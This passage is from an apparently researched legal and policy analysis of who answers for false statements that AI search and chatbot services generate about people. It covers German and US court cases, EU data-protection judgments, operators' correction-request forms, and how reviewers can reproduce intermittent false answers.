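Google told The Decoder that its AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", that the overwhelming majority are accurate, and that people can dig deeper and verify them (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It added that the German ruling was not yet final, and by 12 June it had said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Another court was still relying on the ruling in late September, so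 it had probably not been overturned by then.

An appeal can go only as far as the higher regional court, because German procedure does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in injunction proceedings. The Federal Court of Justice may still consider the question in a different case. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm found a comparable duty in unfair competition law and, as Vetrugno notes, allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Until the Federal Court of Justice rules, other German courts are free to disagree with the Munich court.

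### The Aachen ruling, and what carries over to private individuals

In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, a search marketing trade article dated 29 October 2026, Forrester (2026) wrote that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. The second court is most likely the Regional Court of Aachen, which issued an injunction against Google on 24 September in case 8 O 268/26. The date fits, and the case, like Forrester's article, concerns conflation.

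The claimant in Aachen had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until June. In late August a colleague pointed out what Google's AI Mode, a part of Google search that answers in full text, produced for his name together with "Freistellung", German for a suspension from work. The answer, described in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), read like a news report that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and taken a six-figure settlement. All of this apparently concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that AI Mode linked as sources did not name the doctor.

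The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mix-up. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's warning letter on 15 September achieved nothing either. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court followed Munich's reasoning and also relied on the fact that Google knew of the error and had refused to act. The court accepted his sworn statement as evidence that the claims were false, and it also knew that the criminal case had been against somebody else.

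They added that Google could easily have checked by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because a model's answer may well agree with an objection just because the objection is in its input. It could agree just as readily with a convicted man who denies his conviction. Opening the linked articles and looking for the doctor's name would have been a better test and hardly more work.

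The count of two is also too low. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg decision of September 2025 that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The trade site PPC Land reports that in the same month a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false AI overview, but rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because it did not find the text false when read in full.

The claimants in the Munich case were companies, but most of the court's reasoning would apply at least as well to a person. Whether Google wrote a sentence doesn't depend on whom the sentence is about. The companies relied on a right that extends to businesses the general right of personality, which primarily protects individuals. A person can usually also sue at home, since EU rules give jurisdiction to the courts where the claimant's interests are centred. Joris Velmaat, the invented plumber, could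 sue in Belgium, although the court there would not have to follow the German distinction between direct and indirect infringers.

Unlike the publishers, private individuals can rely on the GDPR. Munich Regional Court I did not apply it to the publishers because it protects only natural persons. Velmaat could invoke the GDPR's accuracy principle and its rights to rectification and erasure, as the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen did in his complaint about ChatGPT. The controller's duty under the accuracy principle does not depend on a prior complaint.

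Names cause more difficulty for people than for companies. Google argued in Munich that the overviews barely named the publishers, but the court found it enough that readers could identify them. If an answer mentions "Joris Velmaat" and a fraud conviction but not plumbing or Ghent, it may be an accurate statement about his namesake in Antwerp, and Velmaat would have to show that readers would think it was about him. The Aachen doctor did not have this problem because AI Mode had attached the story to his own name and job. But he learned of it only because a colleague searched for his name with one particular word and told him.

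### The American cases

In the United States, a federal statute, Section 230, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. A search engine can therefore usually ignore a defamation complaint about a page it lists. The protection does not cover information that a company itself helped to create, which makes it a doubtful defence for a model's fabrications. Even without that protection, an operator is liable only if the claimant proves defamation and, usually, some fault on the operator's part.

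The first case failed on that point. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. The summary described Walters as a gun rights group's treasurer who was accused of embezzling its money. He had never held that post, and the complaint contained no such allegation.

A Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey of such disputes by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, summarizes the court's three grounds. First, the journalist had not believed the summary, and a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent. Third, he had not shown that the statement harmed him. The survey found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

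The first ground depends heavily on the reader. The journalist had access to the real complaint and had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its own reliability. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may have nothing to compare the answer with. The second ground is harder for a private individual to overcome, because an operator can always point to its general efforts to reduce errors. Walters had to prove more than most plaintiffs because the court regarded him as a public figure, but it held that he had not shown even negligence, which is what a private individual would have to prove. He also never asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

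Two cases against Google are still open. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025 over output from several Google models, including false accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a judge refused Google's request to end the case but, according to 報新聞, has not decided whether the statements are false or whether Google is liable for them. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims and settled in August 2025, when he became an adviser to the company.

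Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview containing the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River put its losses from the alleged defamation in 2024 at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had moved it too late. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed the company, and by mid-November nobody had reported a state court decision on that question.

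The American cases differ less from the German ones than the results suggest. The publishers and the doctor asked for injunctions, which don't require fault under German law. The Americans asked for damages, so fault and harm mattered, as they would in a German damages claim. None of the five disputes in the survey had produced an award of damages by November.

The American claimants were all either public figures or a company that could quantify its losses. A private individual whose neighbours have heard a false story has little evidence of harm to show a court, and the legal costs alone may rule out a claim. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the false claim that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal he had exposed. He eventually dropped the matter, mainly because of the legal costs.

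### What the Russmedia judgment adds

The German courts were applying German law on reputation. The CJEU had meanwhile taken a significant step in data protection law in *X v Russmedia Digital* (C-492/23), a December 2025 decision that did not involve AI. An anonymous user had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site's operator removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it.

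The Court held that the site's operator and the user who had posted the advertisement were joint controllers of the personal data in it. Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person they describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person described has given explicit consent or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. EU law's liability exemption for hosting companies does not release the operator from these duties.

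This means AI operators would gain less by establishing that they did not write a generated statement. Russmedia was an intermediary, and nobody suggested that it had written the advertisement. It acted quickly once notified, but it still had duties that began before anyone complained. If a generated statement about a private individual's illness or sex life is personal data, the AI operator could be in a similar position.

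However, the judgment is hard to apply directly to AI models. A classifieds site can hold back an advertisement while it checks who is placing it, but a model's answer appears within seconds and has no advertiser to identify. The Court's reasoning also concerned sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as data about health and sex life, while criminal convictions, the subject of many false statements by models, fall under a separate article. The 2019 judgment that lets search engines wait for a request still stands. An AI service that retrieves and summarizes pages has features of both a classifieds site and a search engine, and the Court has not said which rule applies to it.

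### Author or intermediary

Some people regard the operator of an AI system as the author of the text it generates. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that an AI Overview rewrites other people's words and involves editorial discretion, much as a newspaper article does, and that liability is one of the few ways the public can demand accuracy. It also describes how Air Canada tried to escape a promise made by its chatbot by calling the bot a separate legal entity, an argument a Canadian tribunal rejected in 2024.

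A company that hired people to write a million short biographies a day, without checking them, would be liable for the defamatory ones. It could not argue that there were too many to check, because it chose how many to produce. The operator of a model has made the same choice and earns money from it. Only the operator can reduce the error rate, while the person described has no contract with the operator and may not know it exists. The Munich court's point about the gap in protection is very hard to answer for fabrications, because if the operator is not responsible for them, nobody is.

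The case for treating the operator as an intermediary starts from the fact that users want to find out what the web contains. Search engines have always selected, ranked and excerpted other people's material automatically. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, questions why putting the result into sentences should make it the operator's own statement. Grünecker argues that if every answer counted as the operator's, the operator would have reason to suppress far more than the false ones. An operator could protect itself by having its model refuse to discuss anyone accused of wrongdoing, but a tenant could then not use the model to learn about accusations against a landlord.

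A Berlin court took a view close to this four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume maker had sued over AI answers that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products. The court rejected the claim because users understand such answers as a search format that draws on other people's websites. LG Berlin II (2026) also noted that Google's system writes a new text for every query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an answer. This also means that an operator cannot review an answer before the system generates it.

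The Berlin decision is weaker support than it first appears, because it concerned trademark and competition law and turned on whether Google had used the brand names in its own advertising. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), also notes that each statement in the Berlin overview linked to a search result that supported it. The decisive statements in Munich had no such links, so the two courts may not disagree. Grünecker also relies on the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having written everything their models produce. But that code is voluntary and does not cover compensation for false statements.

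These cases suggest that who is answerable should depend on where the statement came from. If a model reports a real lawsuit with a link to the page, or repeats a newspaper's mistake, the operator is doing roughly what a search engine does, and Google's claim to reflect the web is reasonable. The claim fails when the model conflates people or fabricates something, because the web contains no such statement about that person.

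When a model answers from its weights alone, the operator is more clearly the author, because there is nobody else to sue. But the Munich court's point that Google could have compared its text with the sources does not apply.

An operator that uses retrieval can check some claims before displaying an answer, although it cannot know whether every sentence is true. Software can test whether a damaging claim about a named person appears in the retrieved pages, and whether those pages name that person. This test would probably have stopped the worst claims in both Munich and Aachen.

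Such a test would block many correct answers if it applied to everything. The Decoder reports an analysis by the startup Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not adequately support 56% of the correct ones. A strict test would therefore have blocked about half of all the overviews despite their being correct, along with the false ones. If the test applied only to accusations against private individuals, it would affect far fewer answers, and the public could more easily do without those.

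### What happens to a system built on requests

A search engine's duty to act begins when it receives a request, whereas an author commits the violation as soon as the text appears on someone's screen, and a complaint only makes the violation harder to excuse. If an AI operator is treated as an author, it could lose a case over a statement that nobody had reported to it.

People would probably still send a request before suing. German claimants normally send a warning letter first, because if they go straight to court and the other side concedes at once, they may have to pay the costs. After a complaint, the operator also loses its best excuse, that it didn't know about the statement. Google lost in Munich and Aachen after receiving two complaints in each case, and neither court had to decide what its obligations would have been without them. The most likely near-term outcome is a rule like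 the one for autocomplete, under which the words count as the operator's own but it has to check them only after notice. The notice would no longer have to prove an obvious violation.

Such a rule would still reverse the outcome in doubtful cases. A search engine that cannot tell whether a complaint is justified can leave the link up, because the violation is not obvious. Under Munich's approach to proof, an AI operator that cannot tell whether Velmaat caused an explosion would have to stop repeating the claim, because it could not show that the claim was true. An AI company therefore could not safely refuse many requests that a search engine could, and Google's grant rates would be a poor guide to how often it should grant requests.

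Agreeing to a complaint would not close the matter either. A delisted link stays out of the results, but a generated statement can return after it has been corrected. In Munich the overview had already improved, but the court still granted the injunction. Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop making the statements, and nothing ruled out its algorithms producing them again. The operator therefore has to answer for what its system generates in reply to future questions.

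Operators that face this risk have good reason to act before anyone complains. They can check accusations against sources, or have the model decline to answer questions about people on whom there is little material. They would still need a way to receive complaints, because checking against sources cannot catch a false newspaper report, and often only the person described knows that a statement is false.

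## Taking in a request: identity, evidence and reproducing the output

Google opened its delisting form at the end of May 2014, about two weeks after the CJEU's judgment. The first version, which Google called "an initial effort", required a full name and a copy of a valid photo ID, according to eWeek's *Google Posts Request Form in EU to Remove Personal Info Online*. By 2019 the company accepted other documents as proof of identity. According to Bertram and colleagues, a requester also had to supply the exact URLs, the searches that led to them, a short comment on how the pages related to the requester, and a country. At least one reviewer read each request, checked that it was usable and that the requester was not an impostor, and could write back for more details.

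Microsoft's *Request to Block Bing Search Results In Europe* is stricter. Requesters must enter only the name they searched for, so "Policeman John Doe" is not acceptable. Names with and without accents count as different searches, so requesters must enter both. They must also state whether they are public figures or have a role involving "leadership, trust or safety", such as teaching or medicine. Each form can cover only one topic, and the requester signs sworn statements at the end. Microsoft explains in *Submitting privacy-related requests to block results in the EU* that it may also check other sources and may reconsider a request later.

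The most useful item on either form is the URL, because it takes the reviewer straight to the page in dispute.

### Mistakes, forgeries and delays

From 2016 onwards, a quarter of URLs failed because of filing mistakes, roughly 480,000 in a little over three years. Some people asked Google to delist facebook.com when they meant a single profile. Others gave addresses that were not in Google's index, including more than 6,000 shortened goo.gl links, for which Google had to ask for the full address. Bertram and colleagues set aside only 62,045 URLs as malformed over the whole five years, so checking only the format would have caught at most about one mistake in eight. Looking up each address in the index as the requester filled in the form would probably have caught many more.

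Some requesters lied. One had two convictions for domestic violence from the previous five years and told Google, truthfully, that the first was "spent" under local law. The requester did not mention the second conviction and claimed that all the pages were about the first. Reviewers noticed, and Google refused the request.

Google delisted 150 URLs for a businessman convicted of benefit fraud after he sent reviewers a forged document as proof that he had been acquitted. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about that acquittal. Reviewers went back to the document he had sent them, recognised the forgery and restored all the links. Google might never have found out if he had not made the later request.

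A forged acquittal would be even harder to catch if the disputed statement came from a model's weights, because there would be no web page to check the document against. An AI operator that accepts court documents should therefore confirm important ones with the court or a public register. Google apparently did not do this in the businessman's case.

In its first two months of handling delisting requests, Google took a median of 85 days to reach a decision, because reviewers were still working out what counted as inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive. After January 2017 the median was 6 days per URL. AI operators can borrow some of the rules that search reviewers developed, but they should also expect to be slow at first, because many complaints about generated statements have no precedent. They have less time than Google did, since the GDPR normally requires a reply within a month.

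### The routes that AI operators offer

Among five large AI operators, OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* directs people to an online privacy portal, where they choose "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". They do not need a ChatGPT account, and an authorised representative can file for them. They can object to information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. These grounds are close to those the CJEU listed in 2014.

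OpenAI's form asks for the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, links to specific chats, detailed reasons for the request, proof of identity and a contact email address. OpenAI also recommends including any URLs that the chats cited. Its staff assess each request individually and may ask for more information. They rely on what the requester sends to judge accuracy, because OpenAI "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Microsoft's commitment for Bing is broader, as its reviewers may look beyond the form.

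OpenAI does not promise to approve a request, and approval does not affect search engines or the original websites. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds that the company will consider corrections and removals in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". A requester could therefore prove that a statement is false and still be told that OpenAI can't fix it. The company also keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied.

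Many private individuals will struggle to meet the requirement for chat links. The doctor in the Aachen case learned from a colleague what Google's AI Mode had written about him. Someone who hears from a customer what ChatGPT wrote about them has no chat of their own to link to, and they may get a harmless answer when they ask the same question.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), people can object to the use of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate data in its Gemini chatbot's answers, either through Google's Help Centre or by selecting "Report legal issue" below an answer. Van Lynden wrote in *AI Right to Be Forgotten* (November 2026) that Google had no dedicated route for requests about Gemini or AI Mode. Google's notice contradicts this for Gemini. He may be right about AI Mode, which is not on the notice's list of covered products. However, Google did send the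 Munich publishers to an online form when they complained about AI Overviews.

Van Lynden also reports that AI companies often require requesters to have an account and often miss the one-month deadline. He founded a Dutch firm that files such requests for clients, so he has seen many of them, but he also profits if people think they need help. He gives no figures for how often either problem occurs.

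Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asks for a name, an email address, screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt and any URLs it referred to. Unlike OpenAI, it asks for the prompt explicitly, and it does not mention proof of identity. In its privacy policy, quoted by the policy-monitoring site ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in outputs but warns that this may not always be possible. xAI, which makes Grok, has a very similar clause, also quoted by ConductAtlas. European requesters have to deal with an American company, since xAI names X.AI LLC in the United States as the controller of their data.

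Microsoft's help pages for its Copilot chatbot offer the least guidance. Microsoft tells users to flag or report a bad answer and refers privacy questions to its general privacy statement. According to Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot (2026), operations teams review this feedback. Neither the help pages nor the note describes a procedure for the person an answer is about, who may not be a user. The same person could, however, file a detailed, signed request about a link on Bing.

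### Why "find everything about me" fails

A complaint that began in the Netherlands shows why an operator cannot find and remove everything false about a person on request. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train any model. They were unhappy with the reply and complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to its Irish counterpart, the Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) sets out what OpenAI told the complainant in November 2024.

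OpenAI said that its training data do not link information to particular identities and that, unlike a search engine, it has no index for finding data about a specific person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and had found no instance of this person's email address, but it acknowledged that such a search would not find everything about someone. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs.

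The Data Protection Commission asked the complainant whether OpenAI's answer was satisfactory, received no reply, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. It did not test OpenAI's account or rule that the answer was good enough. Still, the account is plausible, and Anthropic describes similar limits on finding a person in its own training data.

OpenAI could presumably search its training text for a name as well as an email address. A search for Joris Velmaat, the invented plumber, would return pages about his namesake in Antwerp and miss any page that described him only as "a plumber from Ghent". Somebody would have to sort the results by hand.

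Even a perfect search of a model's training text would not be enough, because that text is a poor guide to the model's answers. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of how the GDPR's rights to correction and erasure apply to AI models, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may not retain something in the text and may generate things that were never there. If a model's answer includes a made-up explosion at Velmaat's workplace, no search of the training text will find it. They conclude that an operator has to examine the model itself.

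The available tests are not designed for one person's complaint. In a common type of privacy audit, developers plant random pairs of information in the training text and later check whether the model reveals them. Grasshoff and colleagues note that only someone who controls the training can run this audit, and that it measures a model's general tendency to leak data. A company that runs another developer's model may have no access to the training text. Asking a model many questions about Velmaat could also reveal private information about other people.

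The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has suggested that requesters supply an exact copy of the content they object to, so that the developer can search its training data for that document. *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticizes this proposal. The proposal could work when a model repeats a real article, but not when the model makes something up, because there is then no document to copy.

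The CNIL also accepts that an operator generally cannot identify a particular person within a model, and may be able to refuse a request by demonstrating this. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this position would give operators an easy way to avoid requests. That risk is real, but it mostly affects requests about everything a model holds. When Velmaat sends in an answer that gives his name, trade and town, the operator only has to deal with that statement, without searching the weights for him, so his complaint should be about the statement.

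### How many times an operator has to ask

A reviewer who receives such a complaint will naturally type in the same question. Suppose that 2% of the answers contain the false claim, and that each answer is independent of the others. A reviewer who tries 50 times, which is more than most people would, still has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing the claim and concluding that nothing is wrong.

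To have a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once, the reviewer needs enough trials, *n*, to bring 0.98^*n* down to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148.3, so 149 trials. Over 10,000 real questions, the same model would give about 200 false answers. The numbers change quickly with the error rate:

| Answers containing the false claim | Chance that 50 trials all miss it | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | False answers in 10,000 questions |
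|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 10 |

Fifty clean answers are weak evidence, because they let a reviewer conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. After the operator has tried to fix the problem, showing with the same confidence that the rate has fallen below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers.

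Very few private individuals will be the subject of 10,000 questions. If people ask about Velmaat 40 times a year, a 2% error rate produces fewer than one false answer a year on average, with a 55% chance of at least one. Even one false answer could lose him a contract, because the people who ask about a plumber are mostly customers, lenders and prospective employers.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer asks the right question. Suppose the false claim appears in 20% of answers to questions that mention Velmaat's gas fitter's licence, and in no others. If a tenth of all questions about him mention the licence, the overall rate is again 2%. A reviewer who enters only his name would not see the claim in 149 trials, or even in 1,000. If the reviewer's question mentions the licence, 14 trials are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once.

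Microsoft's rule for Bing is that requesters should give the name alone. This makes sense for delisting, which applies to searches on a name, but it would be a mistake for a chatbot. In both Munich and Aachen, the false statements appeared when someone added a particular word to the name, and a reviewer who left that word out might well have found nothing.

Repeated trials are also not fully independent. If the service searches the web, 149 trials within a few minutes will probably draw on much the same pages, so the operator should spread them over several days. A reviewer who starts a new chat with only the user's last question may also be testing something different from what the user saw, because, according to Microsoft, Copilot's models use the recent conversation as well as the latest prompt.

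### What to ask for and what to test

A request form for an AI service should ask for the exact prompt, any earlier messages in the conversation, and a copy of the whole answer. It should also ask for the date, the product, the model's name if the screen showed it, and whether the service searched the web. The product and the model can come from different companies. For example, Microsoft builds Copilot on models from OpenAI and other developers as well as its own. A requester can't be expected to know which model produced the answer, so the company that receives the complaint should find out.

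The requester should then mark the sentence they object to and state whether it is false, about somebody else, or true but private or out of date. These answers would also provide figures on alleged inaccuracy, which Google's published categories lack. Each form should cover one claim, even if many prompts produce it, much as Microsoft allows several URLs on one topic.

Proof of identity is less useful for requests about model outputs than for search delisting. It stops a competitor or an ex-partner from filing in Velmaat's name, but it does not show which Joris Velmaat an answer describes. For that, the operator needs a few facts that distinguish him from his namesake, such as his town and trade. The operator should ask only for what it needs, since people who want a company to hold less information about them may reasonably hesitate to send it a passport. Someone who only wants to report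 an invented conviction could start without an identity document, and the operator could ask for one later if needed.

Most of these fields should be optional. People making search delisting requests made many mistakes even with URLs, which they could copy from their browser. Many people will not know which model they used, and those who heard about an answer from someone else may not know the prompt. An operator that rejected incomplete forms would turn away a large share of valid complaints. A button beneath each answer, like Gemini's, could record the prompt, model and date automatically, but only if the person who saw the answer presses it.

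Screenshots are easy to edit. A user can also tell a chatbot to pretend that Velmaat is a convicted fraudster, ask who he is, and submit a screenshot of only the last answer. The operator's own record of the conversation is much better evidence, but it may soon be deleted. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for only 72 hours, and OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. An operator should therefore save the relevant conversation as soon as a complaint arrives. If the chat belongs to someone other than the requester, such as an employer, the operator should check the record without showing the requester the rest of the conversation.

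The operator should next run the reported prompt many times, both on the model version that produced the answer, if it still exists, and on the current one. It should fix the number of trials beforehand and record the result as a count, such as 3 out of 150. It should also try neutral rewordings, other languages the person's customers are likely to use, and the person's name combined with their town or trade. Running each model version with web search on and off helps locate the cause. If the claim appears only with search on, the reviewer should check the retrieved pages first. If it also appears with search off, the model can produce it from its weights.

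Software can run hundreds of trials cheaply, and another model can pick out the answers that seem to contain the claim, so a person only has to read those. An operator should not refuse a request just because it couldn't reproduce the answer. Even with 149 trials, a reviewer would miss one in twenty problems that occur 2% of the time. If the operator's records contain the false statement, the operator doesn't need to reproduce it before taking the complaint seriously.

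### Complaints written with AI

Operators will probably have to do this work for a growing number of people. The Irish regulator had 45% more contacts in 2025 than in 2024, and in the first months of 2026 the number was 60% above its 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. The article reports a conference talk by Paul McDonagh-Forde, the regulator's Brussels attaché. It attributes much of the increase to people drafting complaints with language models and notes the same trend across Europe. The figures cover all kinds of data protection complaints, and the article does not estimate how many were written with AI's help.

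A rise of that size would quickly overwhelm a team with no spare capacity. If reviewers can decide 100 complaints a week and 160 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a week. By the eighth week a new complaint would wait more than a month, and the operator would start to miss the GDPR's deadline. Law firms and reputation agencies, which already file a disproportionate share of search requests, could use the same tools to file even more.

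AI drafting may also help people who cannot afford a lawyer. A chatbot can explain what a form requires and catch an incomplete URL, which might have saved some of the search requests that failed over such mistakes. But it can also add confident legal arguments or invented facts that the requester never checks. Reviewers can no longer treat a careful, well-argued letter as a sign of a serious case. An operator would do better to rely on its form's separate fields and ask the requester to confirm each factual claim, as Microsoft does with its sworn statements.

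Operators cannot refuse a complaint just because a machine wrote it. The GDPR lets them reject "excessive" requests, but the CJEU has held in *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24) that they may do so only in exceptional cases. The Law Society of Ireland reports that a single request can be excessive only if the person is abusing the right in order to engineer an advantage. Someone like Velmaat who uses a chatbot to write a clear letter about a false accusation is not abusing the right, so the operator has to answer the letter.

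## Deciding whether a statement is false

Once an operator has found the disputed statement in its records or reproduced it, someone has to decide whether it is false. Search engines had no clear rule for this until 8 December 2022, when the CJEU held in *TU, RE v Google LLC* that the requester has to prove that a page is wrong. The Court's reasoning assumes that someone other than the operator wrote the page, so it needs testing before anyone applies it to a model.

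### What counts as proof in search

TU headed a group of investment companies, and RE, then his partner, had authority to represent one of them. In 2015 a website run by a New York company published three articles criticising the group's investment model. One article included photographs of TU with a luxury car, a helicopter and an aeroplane. Various publications had accused the New York company of running negative reports about businesses and then offering to delete the reports for money.

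TU and RE asked Google to delist articles that they said contained false claims. Google refused, citing the articles' professional context and arguing that it was unaware of any inaccuracy. Two Cologne courts agreed with Google, the second because TU and RE had not proved the claims false. Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought it unfair to put the whole burden of proof on either side. It suggested that people should first seek at least an interim court order against the publisher, unless the publisher was anonymous or out of reach.

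The CJEU rejected that condition as too heavy. It held that a requester must establish that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, but only has to supply evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. If the requester does have a court decision against the publisher that finds the information at least provisionally inaccurate, the operator must delist the page.

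The Court did not define "manifest" separately. In effect, an inaccuracy is manifest when it is obvious from the evidence that the requester has sent. A plausible article can therefore be manifestly inaccurate if the requester sends an official record that contradicts it. If the requester sends only a denial, even a lurid article may not be. The test applies to factual claims, such as "convicted of fraud", and not to value judgements, such as "a dishonest businessman", because nobody can prove a value judgement true or false.

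The operator does not have to look for facts missing from the request, or arrange an exchange of arguments with the publisher. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious, the operator may keep the link, and the person can go to a data protection authority or a court. Once the operator learns of such proceedings, it must add a warning about them to the search results.

A requester who proves a significant inaccuracy is entitled to delisting. The Court held that the public's right to information does not include a right to false information, so there is no competing right to weigh against the person's privacy.

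The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it decides, had wanted operators to do more. He thought they should carry out whatever checks were within their capacities, according to the Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-460/20* (2022). *An Accurate Thumbnail of European Data Protection and Search Engine Indexing?* (Erdos, 2023) explains that the requester would have provided initial evidence, unless that was manifestly impossible or excessively difficult. The operator would then have checked the requester's claim, if possible by putting it quickly to the publisher. It could have kept the link only if it still had substantial doubts that the information was false, or if the false part was trivial and not sensitive. But the Advocate General also rejected TU and RE's argument that a bare denial should be enough.

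Erdos criticises the judgment for relying heavily on the free expression exception in Article 17 of the GDPR. That exception limits the right to erasure but not the right to rectification or the right to object, and Article 18 lets people have the use of their data restricted whenever they contest its accuracy. He also points out that the judgment covers only requests in which inaccuracy is the sole ground. He would ask more of operators when data of doubtful accuracy is also sensitive, old or about someone outside public life. On that reading, the rule was not meant to decide most complaints from private individuals by itself.

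### Whether the reasons hold for a model

The CJEU put the burden of proof on requesters mainly because a search engine's operator is responsible for displaying a link to a page that somebody else wrote. Investigating the facts would go beyond the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". When an AI model fabricates a statement, there is no other writer, which is why the Munich court refused to treat Google as an intermediary. The AI service's operator also has most of the relevant evidence. It can look up the conversation, run the prompt again and see which pages the service retrieved, while the requester may have only a screenshot.

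The Cologne appeal court had added that an operator usually has no legal relationship with publishers and so cannot establish their side of the story. When a model has fabricated a claim, there is no publisher to ask, which makes the claim harder to investigate. A newspaper article is some evidence for what it reports, because a reporter presumably had grounds for writing it and the newspaper risked a lawsuit by printing it, although the website in TU and RE's case shows how weak that evidence can be. A sentence that a model composed without any source is not evidence. When Joris Velmaat, the invented plumber, denies that he caused an explosion, his denial is the only evidence the reviewer has.

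The Federal Court of Justice also observed that the requester, unlike the operator, knows whether the content is accurate. This also applies to generated statements, but Velmaat may know that a story is false and be unable to prove it. Someone disputing an article about a real trial can send the judgment that acquitted them, whereas someone disputing a fabrication has to prove that an event never happened. Velmaat could show that his gas fitter's licence is valid today, and the fire brigade might confirm that it has no record of an explosion at his address. If the model had instead claimed that he once harassed an apprentice, he could not use any register to disprove it. The CJEU's limit on what a requester must produce would help him a little, but he would still have to show that the claim was obviously false.

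The Court also worried that if operators had to investigate every dispute, they might delist pages almost automatically to avoid the work, and the public would lose information it needs. This worry carries over better, because an AI operator has the same temptation. The loss would usually be smaller, though, because a search engine could still find a true claim that has a source on the web. The Court held that operators should not delist a whole article over a minor error, since readers would lose everything else in it. That matters less for a generated answer, because the operator could in principle remove one sentence and keep the rest.

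The warning about pending proceedings works poorly for fabrications. It helps readers when it appears next to a link to a newspaper article, but in a chatbot's answer it would read "Velmaat disputes that he caused an explosion in 2019", which spreads a story that exists nowhere else. An operator would do better to withhold the claim until the dispute is settled, much as the Advocate General proposed for links in urgent cases.

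*Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The designation reflects ChatGPT's number of users and belongs to a different law, so it does not settle who bears the burden of proof, though OpenAI might cite it to argue that the search rule covers ChatGPT.

### The Holmen complaint

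Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway and has three sons. He holds no public office, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", the answer described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, he had been convicted of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. It added that the case had shocked the country and received wide media coverage.

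The crime was entirely fabricated, but some of the details around it were right. Trondheim is his hometown, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one between his children. These details made the answer more dangerous because a neighbour who checked them against what they already knew about him would have found that they matched, whereas a stranger would have had little reason to believe the story.

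Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint for him with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, alleging that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce accurate results about him. It also asked for a limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

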